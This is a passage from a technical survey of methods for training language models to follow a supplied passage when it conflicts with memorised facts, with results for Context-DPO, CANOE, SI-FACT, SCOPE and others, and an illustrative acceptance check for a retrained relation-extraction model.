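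Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, let the network learn how much to blur each name. It turns a name's embedding into a probability distribution, draws a random point from it, and continues with an equal mixture of that point and the original embedding. Training minimises

total loss = error in predicting the relation + α × information kept about the names.

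The second term grows as a name's distribution moves away from a standard one that is the same for every name, and α balances the two terms. The network therefore has to keep a detail about a name only if it helps enough in predicting relations. The researchers tested the method with RoBERTa and LUKE on TACRED, the financial dataset REFinD and the biomedical dataset BioRED. With replaced names, the F1 scores were:

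| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Blurring | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 63.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| LUKE, REFinD | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| LUKE, BioRED | 51.8 | 53.4 | 58.7 |
| RoBERTa, TACRED | 61.5 | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, REFinD | 72.7 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, BioRED | 47.9 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The variational method clearly beats blurring only for LUKE on TACRED and BioRED. The gains on REFinD are small, perhaps because models trained the ordinary way already lost little performance there when the names changed.

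Both studies changed the names and kept the relation, so they show that a model can still recognise a relation between unfamiliar entities. They don't show whether it would answer "composer" for Eastwood and *Mystic River*, whose familiar names suggest a different relation. Blurring may not help much there, because it has the same weakness as the placeholder prompt with entities of one kind. Mensah and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't easily extend to large language models.

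### Comparing good and bad answers

For large language models, researchers have mostly tried objectives that compare a faithful answer with an unfaithful one. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built pairs of such answers from Wikidata triples. They chose popular entities because models were likely to remember facts about them. GPT-4 wrote a passage for each triple, and the researchers replaced the triple's second entity throughout the passage. The faithful response gives the new entity, and the "stubborn" response gives the original one.

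They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]),

averaged over the pairs. Here x is the passage and question, y⁺ the faithful response and y⁻ the stubborn one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the original.

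For the *Mystic River* item, y⁺ is "composer" and y⁻ is "director". Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of "composer" and halves that of "director", σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends on the change in each probability, so it can fall while "director" is still the more likely answer.

On ConFiQA, the benchmark the researchers built in the same way, the models followed the passage this often when a question required a single fact:

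| Model | Original | With the opinion and instruction prompt | Trained on faithful responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Qwen2's memorisation ratio on these questions fell from 65.4% to 13.5%. Bi and colleagues report improvements of 35% to 280%, which are relative figures averaged over three sets of questions. The 280% for Qwen2 comes mostly from the hardest set, where its rate rose from 10.0% to 54.9%. The models also improved on Natural Questions with substituted answers, so they had learned more than the format of ConFiQA.

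*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes CANOE, a reinforcement learning method that needs no human labels. The model generates its own answers, and a program rewards the good ones. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn Wikidata triples into 10,000 questions with passages. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require the model to combine several facts, some include irrelevant material, and some contradict a known fact because the researchers changed the second entity in the triple.

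The model writes out its reasoning, a long answer and a short one, and can earn three points:

- one if the short answer exactly matches the correct entity
- one if the model can find the correct short answer when the long answer replaces the passage
- one for using the required format.

Training compares several attempts at the same question. If six of eight attempts have the correct short answer, the average reward is 0.75, counting only the first point. Training then makes the six correct attempts more likely and the other two less likely. It pushes harder on each incorrect attempt because its reward is further from the average. If all eight are correct, their rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them. This might limit the decline that Goyal and colleagues found, since questions that a model always gets right from memory would stop influencing it. However, the reward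 doesn't show whether a correct answer came from memory.

Llama 3 8B's average score over 11 tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3. Part of this gain came from a change in the form of the answers. On ordinary factual questions, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7% of responses, while responses containing the correct answer rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%. On ConFiQA, where the passage contradicts the model's memory, responses containing the passage's answer rose from 58.2% to 80.9%.

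Training on faithful responses alone barely helped in the Context-DPO experiments. But when Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way in the CANOE study, using their own 10,000 questions, its exact matches on ConFiQA rose from 49.2% to 65.1%, close to the 66.3% that Context-DPO reached in the same test. The choice and variety of examples may therefore matter as much as the training objective. When they replaced the contradictory passages with factual ones, CANOE still achieved three-quarters of its gain in average accuracy on short answers, though that average includes questions without a conflict.

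Training that improves a model on one task can make it worse on another. On FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions with false passages, Context-DPO reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.0% to 37.5%, while CANOE raised it to 74.6%. Training a model with free-form answers may therefore not improve its ability to choose from a list of relations.

Fu (2025), in *SI-FACT*, compares the model's internal states for different answers instead of their probabilities. Llama 3 8B generated the training data from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and answers. For each question it wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and three bad answers, one with information from outside the passage, one that contradicts the passage and one that doesn't answer the question. For the *Mystic River* item, they might be:

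| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Eastwood was the film's composer. |
| Outside information | Eastwood composed the music and directed the film. |
| Contradiction | Eastwood played no part in the music. |
| Irrelevant | The film has a musical score. |

The answer with outside information is closest to an override, because it is true but the passage supports only half of it. Training minimises

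loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the internal states for the correct answer and its paraphrase, sᵢ is the similarity between the correct answer and each bad answer, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The loss falls as the paraphrase moves closer and the bad answers move away.

The benchmarks, ECARE_KRE and COSE_KRE, test common sense with misleading passages, so they did not vary relations or named entities. Training raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 57.3% to 76.0% on ECARE_KRE and from 39.9% to 54.2% on COSE_KRE. Context-aware decoding, which needs no training, reached 69.8% and 52.9%, so training did little better on COSE_KRE. Fu generated 12,000 training examples, but performance peaked with 1,000.

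### Too much trust or too little

If every training passage contains the answer, a model may learn to take its answer from whatever passage it is given. Of the fine-tuning methods in the 2022 study, training only on relevant passages produced the models that were worst at ignoring irrelevant ones. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied this problem with questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, the model has to accept the premise but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

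Researchers trained small networks on an invented knowledge graph, then fine-tuned them on questions with counterfactual premises. The networks quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the entity named in the premise. This works if the premise puts Paris in Italy and the question asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, but it fails if the premise puts New York in Canada and the question stays the same. Accuracy with irrelevant premises never became high, although a third of the training questions had them.

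Yamin and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can damage stored knowledge. Fine-tuning on a purely factual task caused no such failure, so further training alone does not explain it. But a network that repeats "Canada" may still have the right fact stored and not use it. Asking the same questions without a premise would show whether the fact is lost or unused. When the researchers included the counterfactual questions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type.

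The evidence from larger models is mixed. Fine-tuning on 160 examples made GPT-4o better at ignoring irrelevant premises but made Llama 3.1 8B worse. When the premise contradicted facts it had learned, GPT-4o's accuracy started near the 50% expected from guessing and improved only marginally. Other methods seem to do less harm. After KAFT, PaLM 540B answered 0.7% of closed-book questions with the false answers from its training passages, compared with 0.6% before. Context-DPO changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by at most 2.2 points. Neither figure directly measures how many ordinary facts a model lost through training.

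Fine-tuning can also weaken other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna 7B on tasks with supplied text made it more faithful to that text but reduced its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter responses explained only part of the drop. Such a drop could be acceptable in a model used only to label relations, but not in a general assistant.

Training against misleading text can cause the opposite problem, where a model distrusts text that is correct. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, studied cases in which the model answers a question correctly by itself and a false hint then misleads it. They wrote four versions of 1,000 questions, with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. Their method, SCOPE, uses the DPO loss and prefers the correct response to the misled one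 in all four situations, with equal weight on each. The training questions were separate from the test. For Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

| Method | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text | Correct answers lost to a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
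| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

After training only on misleading hints, the model was much less accurate with a correct hint (56.4%) than with no hint (70.9%), so it had learned to reject hints rather than ignore them. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3 4B, whose accuracy with correct hints fell only from 98.1% to 95.4%. SCOPE reduced Qwen3's share of lost answers from 35.0% to 16.3%, but a warning in the prompt reduced it to 18.3% without training.

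SCOPE's training target is the same answer whatever the added text says. A developer shouldn't copy that target to correct overrides, because in relation extraction the right answer has to change with the passage. SCOPE's balance between situations is still worth copying. As with worked examples in a prompt, the training set also needs passages that state the frequent relation and passages that state no relation.

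### Checking a retrained model

An acceptance check should cover all the situations in which training could have helped or harmed. The invented results below are for 200 pairs whose frequent relation the original model reliably gives without a passage. They show the number of errors before training and after two different training runs:

| Test | Correct answer | Original | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
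| Passage states the rarer relation | the rarer relation | 38 | 15 | 6 |
| Passage states the frequent relation | the frequent relation | 12 | 13 | 41 |
| Passage states no relation | not stated | 24 | 22 | 70 |
| No passage | the original model's answer | 0 | 5 | 52 |

Run A passes because it halves the errors on passages that state the rarer relation and changes the other test results only slightly. Run B makes the fewest errors on those passages but is the worse model, because it often avoids the frequent relation even when the passage states it, names relations the passage doesn't state, and no longer gives many of its original closed-book answers.

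The test pairs should be absent from the training data, and so should some of the tested relations, because a model may improve only on relations in its training data. The original model should also be given the same tests with the best available prompt. If it does as well as the retrained model, there is no reason to accept the risks of training.
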